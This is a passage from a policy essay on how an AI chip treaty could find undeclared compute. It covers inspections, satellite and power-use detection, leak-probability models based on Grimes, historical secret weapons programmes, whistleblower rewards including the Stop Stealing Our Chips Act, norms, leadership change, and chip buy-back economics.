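But finding one offender is much easier than finding all of them. On a list of 10,000 sites, a 1% violation rate means 100 offenders, and 300 inspections will catch three of them on average. After ten years of fresh random samples, inspectors will have caught about 26. Governments can quickly learn from the sample whether to trust the register, but it removes hidden chips at a rate of only 3% a year. To remove them faster, inspectors would have to use each discovery to find others, or concentrate on suspicious sites.

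### Sites that are on no list

A random sample drawn from the register will never include a secret data center that is missing from it, however many inspections there are. Some arms control treaties deal with undeclared sites by allowing challenge inspections, in which one government demands access to a particular place it suspects.

MIRI's draft treaty copies its inspections of suspected sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect it. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the treaty's Executive Council changed the limit.

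The council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either country could formally block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would look very suspicious, but the other country still wouldn't know what was there.

The limit of 20 is a political compromise, as such limits have been before. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

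Challenge inspections are only useful if governments know where to send the inspectors. Satellites can help them find large sites, which have substations, cooling equipment and a lot of waste heat. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI does this from public images. The researchers there count the cooling fans, use them to estimate power consumption, and work out the compute from that. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half their estimate, depending on how fast the fans run.

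Epoch AI's map covered about 15% of the world's delivered AI compute in November 2025 and 26% four months later, so continued searching does find more. But most of the owners of these sites weren't hiding them. Epoch AI may also miss sites below 100 megawatts, and a site near that limit wouldn't be small for a covert project. If cooling and other equipment use as much power as the chips, 100 megawatts is enough for about 70,000 H100s.

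Inspectors could also use electricity records to find chips that the first count missed. One H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so 300,000 of them would draw 210 megawatts before cooling. MIRI suggests that inspectors could visit every aluminium smelter and desalination plant, since these use comparable amounts of power. That would give them a new list of sites to check, including some missing from the chip register. Wasil and colleagues caution that rough energy measurements may reveal only large violations.

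MIRI's appendix on locating existing chips sets deadlines based on cluster size. It also calculates how long a cluster would need to reach 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for training an AI.

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | MIRI's deadline for registration | Time to reach the training limit | Value of satellite images to foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | About 1 day | Very useful |
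| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 4 months | None |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | None |
| 1 | Never | 32 years | None |

The clusters that satellites can't find would also take the longest to train a dangerous AI, which is reassuring as long as each cluster works alone. If several can work together, as Scher and Thiergart expect, training would take less time than the table shows, and inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites. MIRI relies on sales records, black-market investigations, inspections and whistleblowers for these sites.

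### How nuclear inspectors treat missing material

For decades, states have declared how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors have taken measurements to check. The difference between the amount on the books and the amount measured is called material unaccounted for. A difference can arise without theft, because material sticks to the inside of pipes, ends up in waste, and is hard to measure exactly. Inspectors therefore investigate when the difference is too large for the measurement error they would expect.

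These discrepancies don't tend to shrink on their own. A plant that keeps processing material adds new measurement errors every year. If the yearly error is random, with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, the standard deviation of the total grows to 10 kilograms after 25 years. If the instruments are consistently wrong by 2 kilograms a year, the total error reaches 50 kilograms over the same period. The total comes down when someone cleans out the pipes or corrects old records. Chips should be easier to account for, since inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers.

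Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, judges nuclear inspections by whether they caught violations, not by whether old discrepancies shrank. Careful accounting was not enough to catch them. An early system for checking that states weren't building nuclear weapons focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

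Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, including through new agreements that made it politically easier to inspect suspect sites. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest systems that governments have widely adopted, though some failures could remain unknown. The improvement came after governments gave inspectors new powers, which suggests that repeating a weak audit of chips every year would probably achieve little.

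It is uncertain whether governments would grant such powers for AI. Daley argues that better monitoring can make them less willing to cooperate, because the data that reveal a violation may also reveal military or commercial secrets. If a government restricts access for this reason, the other side becomes more suspicious and asks for more access. A later audit could then have less access than an earlier one.

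### Whether old gaps become harder to close

Evidence also disappears over time. Resellers go out of business, employees forget, and companies delete old files. Tom's Hardware notes that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers. If auditors can't establish where a chip went during the first count, an investigator ten years later may have even less evidence.

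Scrapping makes this worse. Suppose owners eventually discard 15 million of 20 million original chips, and their disposal records are off by 2%. The error is then 300,000 chips, as large as the gap in the earlier example, so auditors could no longer tell a hidden stock of that size from record-keeping errors.

A regime could prevent much of this by copying all the sales and factory records on its first day and certifying every scrapped chip from then on. Investigators could then check new leads against the copies. If a missing server turned up in year eight, they could still look up who had bought it and what else had been in the shipment. Investigators couldn't recover records that companies had lost before the regime began, but those records would mostly concern older chips with fairly little compute.

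Even with good archives, most of the discoveries would probably come in the first few years, while sellers and buyers are still around to answer questions. MIRI's draft plans for a similar pattern. After the first 100 days, its international inspectors would shift to long-term intelligence gathering, aimed mainly at secret state projects.

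## Whether insiders reveal hidden chips

Once inspectors have no more records to check, they will need insiders to talk to them. How often someone at a hidden data center would do this depends on how many people know about the site, how long they have to keep it secret and, most of all, how willing each of them is to talk.

### Who has to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the employees who would have information about a large undeclared stock of compute. Some design, build, maintain or guard the data center. Others supply its chips and power, or handle its money and contracts. AI researchers use the chips, and officials order and coordinate the project.

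The research team alone can be large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out most of the people who build and run the data centers. A secret project would presumably try to use fewer people, and many of them would know only part of what it was doing. An electrician, for example, can see that a building is full of servers without knowing whether the owner has registered them.

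The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, and most of them didn't know what they were helping to make. The American public learned of the project in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima, but Soviet intelligence had known for years from informants such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Under a treaty on AI chips, a leak to the rival government alone could be enough, since that government most needs to know about hidden chips.

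The number of people who have ever known a secret can only go up. If a site has 1,000 staff and replaces 100 of them each year, about 2,000 people will have worked there after ten years. Former staff may be a bigger risk than current ones, because security officers see less of them and some leave with a grudge or move abroad. But their information goes out of date, especially if the chips have moved since they left.

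### A simple model of leaks

The chance that at least one insider exposes a secret is roughly

P = 1 − exp(−qNt)

where q is the chance that any one person exposes it in a given year, N is the number of people who know, and t is the number of years. Multiplying q, N and t gives the expected number of leaks. If people act independently, the chance of no leaks at all is exp(−qNt), and the chance of at least one is whatever remains.

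Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a slightly more complicated version of this formula to test the plausibility of conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He estimated q from three real secrets that had come out. His lowest estimate is about four in a million per person per year, and his highest is about 60 times that. The table applies both estimates to 1,000 people, along with a rate of 0.1%, a round number not based on data.

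| Chance that one person exposes the secret in a year | Expected leaks in ten years | Chance of exposure in one year | Chance of exposure in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000409% (Grimes's lowest) | 0.04 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.0245% (Grimes's highest) | 2.45 | 22% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

If one person in a thousand talks each year, a secret shared by 1,000 people is almost certain to come out eventually. At Grimes's lowest rate, the same people would probably keep it for their whole careers. So the argument that "someone always talks" depends on the value of q, and few of the people who make it give a number.

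The one-year column also gives the annual loss rate from leaks, assuming every hidden site has 1,000 insiders and inspectors seize the chips after each leak. A rate of 0.4% would barely affect the untracked stock, while 22% would remove more than nine-tenths of it in ten years if nobody replaced the chips.

### Where the rates come from

Grimes estimated q from three American scandals, assuming in each case that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out. Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme after about six years. In the Tuskegee study, the Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, and Peter Buxtun exposed it 25 years after penicillin had made withholding treatment indefensible. Frederic Whitehurst revealed unsound forensic work at the FBI about six years after the bureau had learned of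 it.

These estimates depend heavily on how many people are assumed to have known. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, although he thought far fewer knew about the programme, because he wanted to err in the conspirators' favour. If only 1,000 had known, the estimated leak rate per person would be 30 times higher, and a group of 1,000 would have about a 71% chance of exposure within ten years, instead of 4%.

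Using only secrets that came out has the opposite effect, because it makes people seem more likely to reveal secrets than they are. Grimes accepts this but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh it. Nobody can really check, because the answer depends on how many secrets have never come out. South Africa built six nuclear weapons but confirmed this only in 1993, when its president announced that it had already dismantled them.

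The three cases also come from a country with a free press and courts that can overrule the government. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. On this view, q depends on the insider's circumstances. An engineer in a police state, whose family would suffer for any disclosure, will have a much lower q than an American contractor with access to a lawyer and a journalist. Governments designing a treaty can try to raise q, and several proposals include rewards and protections for this purpose.

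A smaller problem is that Grimes multiplied the current yearly risk by the total time elapsed, so his calculated chance of exposure can fall as insiders die, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* fixes this by adding up the risk over time, which also makes it easy to include former staff. In the earlier example of a site that replaces 100 of its 1,000 workers each year, counting everyone who has ever worked there raises the ten-year total from 10,000 person-years to 15,000. At Grimes's lowest rate, the chance of exposure rises from 4% to about 6%.

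A more serious objection is that leaks aren't independent. People who usually stay silent may talk when their government loses a war, purges its officials or starts to collapse. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.001% chance of talking in a normal year and a 0.1% chance in a crisis. Ten normal years give a 10% chance of exposure, while nine normal years and one crisis give 66%. For a regime meant to last decades, the number of crises could matter more than the number of staff.

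### Technicians at scattered sites

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers an illegal project that trains an AI on chips hidden across tens of thousands of small sites. Technicians would have to visit each site for setup and maintenance, and MIRI argues that nobody could guarantee that every technician would keep quiet. It also proposes a stricter registration rule that would force such a project to use five times as many sites, which would require more visits and probably more technicians.

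The argument is right about guarantees, but it doesn't give a probability. If each technician looked after 100 sites, a project with 20,000 sites would need only 200 technicians. If each technician had a 0.1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be about 18% a year and 45% over three years. At Grimes's highest rate, it would be about 5% a year.

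Some technicians might also not know that anything was wrong, since each site could look like a small, legal installation. But one report might expose much more than one site. MIRI thinks inspectors may find evidence at one location that leads them to the rest of the network.

### Secret weapons programmes

State weapons programmes are a better comparison than American scandals for a government hiding chips from a treaty partner. Several broke treaties, employed hundreds or thousands of people, and stayed hidden for years.

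The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that secretly developed biological weapons. It began work around 1974 and came to employ roughly 30,000 people. Western governments had suspicions but didn't grasp its scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who headed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in much more detail.

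Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Several thousand people worked on the program while international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites. It stayed secret until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. A defector then described the enrichment equipment, and inspectors with much stronger powers found it.

Iraq's biological weapons programme was much smaller, probably employing a few hundred people, and Iraq denied it for four years after the war. Inspectors grew suspicious because Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them in weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Before inspectors had interviewed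 him, Iraq admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents and led the inspectors to a huge collection of documents stored at a chicken farm.

The leak model leaves out one effect of Kamel's defection. The Iraqi government couldn't know what he would reveal, so it confessed to things it feared he would tell the inspectors anyway. A senior defector can therefore prompt a government to disclose information before he has told inspectors anything.

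With rough staff numbers, these programmes can test Grimes's rates.

| Programme | Years until the main exposure | Assumed staff | Leaks expected at Grimes's lowest rate | Leaks expected at his highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 15 | 30,000 | 1.8 | 110 |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2 | 11 |
| Iraqi biological weapons | 10 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.7 |

Grimes's highest rate predicts far too many leaks for the two large programmes, and a rate of 0.1% would predict 450 for Biopreparat. Most Biopreparat staff probably didn't know enough to expose it. But even if only 300 knew enough, a rate of 0.1% would predict four or five leaks in 15 years, and the chance of no leaks would be about 1%. A rate of 0.1% therefore looks too high for secretive dictatorships in normal times. Grimes's highest rate fits the small Iraqi programme fairly well, perhaps because a larger share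 of its staff understood what they were working on. These comparisons are imprecise because each programme had only one main exposure.

Iran's case is less clear because no good public figures exist for how many people knew. In 1985 Iran began a secret programme to develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a large nuclear site at Natanz, which turned out to be an enrichment plant. The group may have learned this from people inside Iran or from a foreign intelligence service. Western intelligence agencies discovered a smaller enrichment plant at Fordow while it was under construction. The United States, Britain and France announced it in September 2009, days after Iran had told inspectors about it.

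Iran kept its early centrifuge research secret for about 17 years, but its enrichment plant at Natanz became public about two years after construction began. A big hidden data center would probably also be hard to keep secret, since building it involves contractors and heavy equipment from the start. A few thousand chips in an existing building would be easier to hide, as the early research was.

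### When nobody believes the insider

Insiders who talk don't always expose the secret. According to Grimes, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Outsiders can be just as hard to convince. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Reports from émigrés reached the West within a year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found that explanation plausible for much of the 1980s. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

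Governments also believe the wrong insiders. Kamel told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but American officials later said little about this and cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid weapons. They relied instead on an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball, who had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, searches found neither the laboratories nor any stockpiles of biological weapons, and Curveball eventually admitted that he had made the story up.

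The model can allow for this if q includes only the tips that lead inspectors to the chips. With 1,000 insiders at Grimes's highest rate, the chance of exposure over ten years is 91% if every tip leads inspectors to the chips, and 56% if only one in three does.

A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The US could still have a lot of ambiguous evidence, including reports from informants whom nobody fully trusts. Algorism's critique of Plan A considers people's conduct a weaker part of the plan than its technology. American presidents might be less willing to believe an informant if they want the deal to survive than if they want to leave it.

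Claims about hidden chips should be easier to check than claims about most other secrets. If an informant gives an address and a few serial numbers, inspectors can compare them with sales records before they visit. This would have been much harder with the laboratories Curveball described, which were supposedly mounted on trucks.

### What silence tells inspectors

How much inspectors should infer from silence depends on how likely insiders are to talk. Suppose inspectors initially see a 20% chance of a secret project with 1,000 insiders, then hear nothing for ten years. If each insider talks at Grimes's highest rate, a real project would have had only a 9% chance of staying hidden, so the inspectors should lower their estimate to about 2%. At his lowest rate, they should lower it only to about 19%.

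A government that trusts its whistleblower programme too much could assume its partner is complying when the partner is only keeping its chips well hidden. Inspectors could learn something about q from the hidden sites they do find. If they find five through power records and none of the staff had ever contacted them, a lack of reports from elsewhere is weak evidence that no chips are hidden there.

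### What proposals offer insiders

Most proposals aim to make it safer and more profitable for insiders to report hidden chips. MIRI says its draft treaty offers incentives and safe harbour to researchers who report secret operations. Baker and colleagues propose a fuller programme of anonymous reporting, financial rewards and asylum. They also suggest training, and public statements by political leaders, so that employees see reporting as legitimate.

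Rewards could attract people who invent violations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. They point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their tips about financial crimes. These tips contributed to about $2 billion in fines in 2023.

Money is little use to an insider who can't get a message out, and encrypted internet services don't help much if the government has put a camera in the room or tampered with the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that each country regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the other side's inspectors control. Everyone would go, and all visits would last equally long, so nobody would stand out by going or by staying to talk. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could ask only about agreed subjects.

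During a visit, employees could privately read their employer's declarations about their own work. This could catch violations that the employees don't know about. For example, a technician who has never heard of a secret project could notice that the company listed 2,000 chips in a building where the technician remembers installing 4,000.

This works much better for declared sites than for hidden ones. A government won't send inspectors the staff of a data center it says doesn't exist. It might also leave people out or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking employees' publications, whether they know what their job requires, and whether the total number of staff is normal for that kind of work. These checks might reveal, for instance, that a well-known researcher has stopped publishing and isn't on any company's list. But suppliers have too many workers to check them all. TSMC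 and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees.

Inspectors could also interview people who don't intend to reveal anything, and look for contradictions between their accounts. Baker and colleagues think more reliable lie detectors would strengthen these interviews, but don't recommend developing the technology because governments could abuse it. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects better lie detectors to help rule out covert projects by 2040.

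Protection after a disclosure is also hard to promise. Kamel went back to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam Hussein offered him a pardon, and was killed within days. Asylum would have to cover an informant's family and last for life, and even then a potential informant would have to trust a foreign government to keep its word. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. They still see an advantage in starting with these programmes, because they require no new technology.

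### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The United States may soon try a version of this for export controls. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report illegal chip exports to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025), from Representative Tom Kean's office, had announced a House version the previous December, with sponsors from both parties. The Senate's bill was still pending in the House on 11 June 2026, when a law firm published *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) on whistleblower.law.

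Under the House version, an informant would receive 10% to 30% of the fine if the government collected more than $1 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A $20 million fine would bring a reward of $2 million to $6 million. People who report together would share the reward. Foreigners could qualify, which matters because much of the smuggling happens outside the United States. The bill would also set up a public website for tips and a faster review process, and let informants sue employers who retaliate. The two versions may differ, because the Senate replaced the text of its own bill on the floor before passing it, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

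Potential informants have plenty to report. Epoch AI found that indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, less than half of its median estimate of the total. An accountant at a server reseller, for example, may know about some of the rest but currently has little reason to risk reporting it.

The bill would do much less to help expose a secret government data center. The reward comes out of a fine, and the United States can't fine the Chinese government or collect from a company that does no business outside China. An engineer in a Chinese state laboratory also couldn't make use of the right to sue an employer. A treaty organisation would need its own money for rewards, and could perhaps pay a set amount for each chip that inspectors recover. If the bill becomes law, its first few years would provide badly needed data on how often people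 in the chip trade come forward when offered a reward.

### Whether AI reduces the number who know

AI could let a secret project run with far fewer people. It already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Baker and colleagues warn that automating AI research would make whistleblower programs less effective. They expect some people to remain, including leaders and the workers who build and maintain data centers or oversee AI systems.

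How much AI reduces the risk of exposure by replacing staff depends largely on which jobs it replaces. A project might have 300 researchers, each with a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a year, and 700 other workers with a 0.01% chance each. Researchers might be more likely to talk because they understand the project better and have more contacts abroad. The chance that someone exposes the project in a year is then about 31%. If AI replaces 90% of the researchers, the staff shrinks by only about a quarter, but the yearly chance of exposure falls to about 10%.

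Baker and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A secret project could remove this behaviour, but whoever removed it would be another person who could reveal the project.

The fall from 31% to 10% also assumes that the researchers who leave never talk. If they remain as likely to talk as before, the risk stays at 31%, because the same 1,000 people still know. Automation would therefore help a new project that never hires many researchers much more than an old one that lays off its researchers.

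## Whether holders give hidden chips up

Holders can also decide to give up their hidden chips. The LessWrong reader who expects the untracked stock to shrink was partly counting on changing attitudes, new leaders and buy-backs to bring this about. No one has tried any of this with AI chips, but governments have a long record of giving up secret weapons, or refusing to, and several countries have tried to buy guns from their citizens.

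### Whether hiding chips becomes shameful

Companies keep the location of many of their AI chips private, and few people think worse of them for it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how attitudes to a practice like this can change. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to accept a new standard of behaviour. Once about a third of the world's states have accepted it, others tend to follow quickly, often because they want to look respectable rather than because the arguments have convinced them. Eventually officials take the standard for granted and rarely think about breaking it.

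The campaign against landmines shows that a norm can lead governments to give up things they already own. About 60 states supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty that December. The treaty's members have since destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. But landmines are cheap, and most of these governments had little use for them. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

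Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that some states matter much more than others, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. For AI chips, these would be the United States and China. A hundred governments with no large data centers could condemn hidden chips without giving anything up, and it might make little difference.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald makes a stronger case for norms in her work on the "nuclear taboo". She argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945, because it also held back against enemies that had none. American officials in the 1950s disliked the taboo and tried to make nuclear weapons seem ordinary. Public opinion at home and abroad made this too politically damaging, so a norm can restrain a government even when its officials oppose it.

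The nuclear taboo is against using the weapons, though, and nine states still own about 12,000 of them. Everyone would know if a state used one, but nobody can shame a government over a data center they have never heard of. A norm against hidden chips would therefore have to influence mainly the people who know about them. In the leak model, it would raise q, each insider's chance of exposing the secret in a given year. With 1,000 insiders, doubling q would raise the ten-year chance of exposure from 4% to 8% at Grimes's lowest rate, and from 91% to 99% at his highest.

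Skeptics reply that states obey norms mostly when it suits them. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. The nuclear taboo may also be weaker than it looks. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about an imaginary war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would spare the United States an invasion with heavy casualties. Nearly 60% approved of the strike, although it would kill 100,000 civilians.

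A norm against hiding chips has a serious weakness with governments. The more powerful AI becomes, the more a government could gain from a secret stock, so the temptation to hide chips would grow just when the norm mattered most. The norm would probably work better on companies and private owners, who gain less from secrecy and need customers, banks and employees to keep dealing with them.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people can fear AI and still want their own government to keep some chips in reserve. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggests that national leaders could promote the reporting of hidden chips as a "patriotic or humanitarian duty". It also assumes that governments would sign such a treaty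 only if concern about AI were already widespread. If so, a norm of reporting hidden chips would start with some public support, at least in countries where the public had pushed for the treaty.

### What a new leader does with a secret

Someone has to tell each new leader about a secret programme. When Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945, Harry Truman had been vice-president for 12 weeks and knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb. His officials briefed him, he let the work continue, and the United States bombed Hiroshima less than four months later. A new leader can instead end the programme quietly, disclose it, or expand it.

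South Africa is the best example of a new leader ending a secret weapons program. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the dismantling of the country's six nuclear weapons. He had known about them for years as a minister, so learning of them didn't prompt his decision. The war in Angola was ending, Cuban troops were leaving the region, and the Soviet threat had faded. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. Some historians think the white government didn't want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

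South Africa finished dismantling its nuclear weapons in 1991 but didn't admit that they had existed until 1993. A government could similarly stop hiding chips without admitting that it had hidden them, by listing them in its next declaration as new purchases. The untracked stock would shrink, but inspectors might never learn why.

Argentina and Brazil both developed uranium enrichment in secret under military rule. Argentina's generals announced their enrichment plant in November 1983, weeks before they handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. He later showed the plant to his Brazilian counterpart. In Brazil, the first civilian president in two decades, José Sarney, let the armed forces continue their secret programme. In 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the military had apparently dug for nuclear tests. A year later, the two countries set up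 a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

Democracy alone doesn't explain this, since Sarney kept the programme going for five years. The rivalry between the two countries had been easing since about 1980, both were deep in debt, and both wanted access to foreign technology. Both kept enrichment but put it under inspection, and inspection would be enough to take chips out of the untracked stock.

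Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in December 2003 without a change of leader. Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled for 34 years, wanted an end to sanctions. His officials had begun secret talks with Britain and the United States in March, as the invasion of Iraq was starting. In October, Italian authorities seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya. Scholars still argue over whether sanctions, the war or the seizure mattered most.

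After rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi in 2011, Libya's new government declared chemical weapons that he had kept back. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, but Bashar al-Assad hid part of its stock. The government that replaced him in December 2024 invited inspectors to look for what was left. These cases suggest that secrets are much more likely to come out after a revolution than after an ordinary succession. The two cases also give other rulers a reason not to disarm, and North Korean officials have often cited Gaddafi's fate.

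Many secret programmes have outlived the leaders who started them. The Soviet biological weapons programme survived three changes of leader and continued under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was otherwise eager to end the Cold War. Every Israeli prime minister since the 1960s has kept the country's nuclear weapons and declined to confirm that they exist. In North Korea, Kim Jong Il inherited a nuclear programme in 1994 and secretly added uranium enrichment to it. His son Kim Jong Un expanded it much further and carried out four of the country's six nuclear tests.

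A later leader can undo a decision to stop, as happened in India. Morarji Desai, who became prime minister in 1977, opposed nuclear weapons, and work on them slowed. Indira Gandhi returned to power in 1980 and let the scientists resume. In 1998, Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered nuclear tests within two months of taking office, 24 years after India's only previous test.

Most leaders who ended programmes did so after the threat that had justified them had faded, while those who continued them usually still had enemies. This makes it hard to tell how much the change of leader itself mattered. It probably matters mainly because successors can blame their predecessors. Collor and the new Syrian government could expose a secret without confessing to anything. But Gorbachev would have had to admit that his own party had been breaking a treaty for 15 years, and a hand-picked successor is in much the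 same position.

This makes leadership change a weaker safeguard on the Chinese side of an agreement between the United States and China. Since the middle of 1989, the American presidency has changed hands six times, usually from one party to the other, while the top job in the Chinese Communist Party has changed hands twice. If each new leader had a 20% chance of ending a secret programme, the programme would have an 80% chance of surviving one succession and a 51% chance of surviving three. With one succession every eight years, that is a loss rate of less than 3% a year.

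Even this is too favourable if some successors enlarge the programme. If 20% of new leaders end it, 10% double it and the rest leave it unchanged, the hidden stock shrinks by only 10% per succession on average. The true percentages are unknown, and the historical record is a poor guide because it omits undiscovered programmes.

Companies change leaders too, and the prospects for disclosure are better there. A new chief executive, or a firm that has just bought a competitor, may find undeclared chips that somebody else chose to hide. Since 2023, the US Justice Department has generally declined to prosecute companies that discover crimes at a business they have bought, provided they report the crimes within six months of the purchase and remedy them. A monitoring regime could easily copy this rule.

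### What a chip is worth to its holder

A buy-back is aimed at holders who care about money. Someone who does will sell a hidden chip if

B > V − pF

where B is the price offered, V is what the holder expects to earn by keeping the chip, p is the chance of getting caught, and F is the cost of getting caught, including the loss of the chip. The formula assumes that sellers get immunity. Without it, handing in a chip would amount to turning yourself in, and very few people would do it at any reasonable price.

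Rental rates give a rough idea of V. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, renting an H100 cost about $2.10 an hour in December 2025, and renting an A100 cost $1.35. An H100 rented out continuously at that rate would bring in about $18,400 a year. But Princeton CITP argues that these rates were barely above the cost of running the chips. They had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour for an H100.

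The table assumes that running costs were 80% of the December 2025 rent, that the holder plans to use the chip for three more years, that inspectors have a 5% chance of finding it each year, and that getting caught costs $50,000 per chip. The last column uses the peak rent for an H100 with the same running costs.

| | A100 | H100 | H100 at peak rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $1.35 | $2.10 | $8.00 |
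| Running costs per hour | $1.08 | $1.68 | $1.68 |
| Profit over three years (V) | $7,100 | $11,000 | $166,000 |
| Expected penalty (pF) | $7,100 | $7,100 | $7,100 |
| Lowest price the holder would accept | About $0 | $3,900 | $159,000 |

At the December 2025 rents, a government could get A100s almost for free by offering an amnesty, and H100s for a few thousand dollars each. At the peak rent, it would have to pay about five times what a new H100 cost in 2025. A monitoring regime might well push rents up, because some customers will pay a lot for unmonitored chips if governments limit the production of new chips or the use of registered ones. A successful regime could therefore make its own buy-back far more expensive.

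Governments could afford to buy hidden chips even at $159,000 per H100-equivalent, though finding willing sellers would be harder than raising the money. Buying the 300,000 H100-equivalents that Plan A might miss would cost about $48 billion, roughly 7% of what five American technology companies planned to spend in 2026.

A government can also make people more willing to sell by raising the expected penalty, but harsh laws may not raise it, because courts can impose much lighter sentences than the maximum. WGBH's *Australia Says Gun Amnesty Netted 57,000 Illegal Weapons* (2018) gives the maximum penalty for owning an unregistered gun in Australia as 14 years in jail and a fine of US$225,000. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, cite a study of 284 people convicted in New South Wales of having a gun without a licence, an offence that carried up to two years in prison. Only 11 went to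 prison. Most were only fined, and the average fine was A$439. At that average, a holder with a 14% chance of being caught over three years would face an expected fine of about A$60.

### What gun buy-backs have recovered

Australia's best-known buy-back followed the April 1996 massacre at Port Arthur, where a gunman killed 35 people. The federal and state governments banned self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and gave owners 12 months to hand them in for their market value. Owners surrendered 643,726 guns, for about A$500 each. Reuter and Mouzos estimate that this was about 20% of all the guns in the country. Estimates of the share of banned guns recovered range from 40% to 80%, because nobody knew how many of them there had been.

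Most of these guns had been legal until the ban, so they resemble chips that a company bought openly and then has to declare. But owners also handed in guns that the authorities hadn't known about. In the state of Victoria, roughly 42,000 of the about 210,000 banned guns handed in had never been registered. This is probably the best evidence that a buy-back can reduce an untracked stock.

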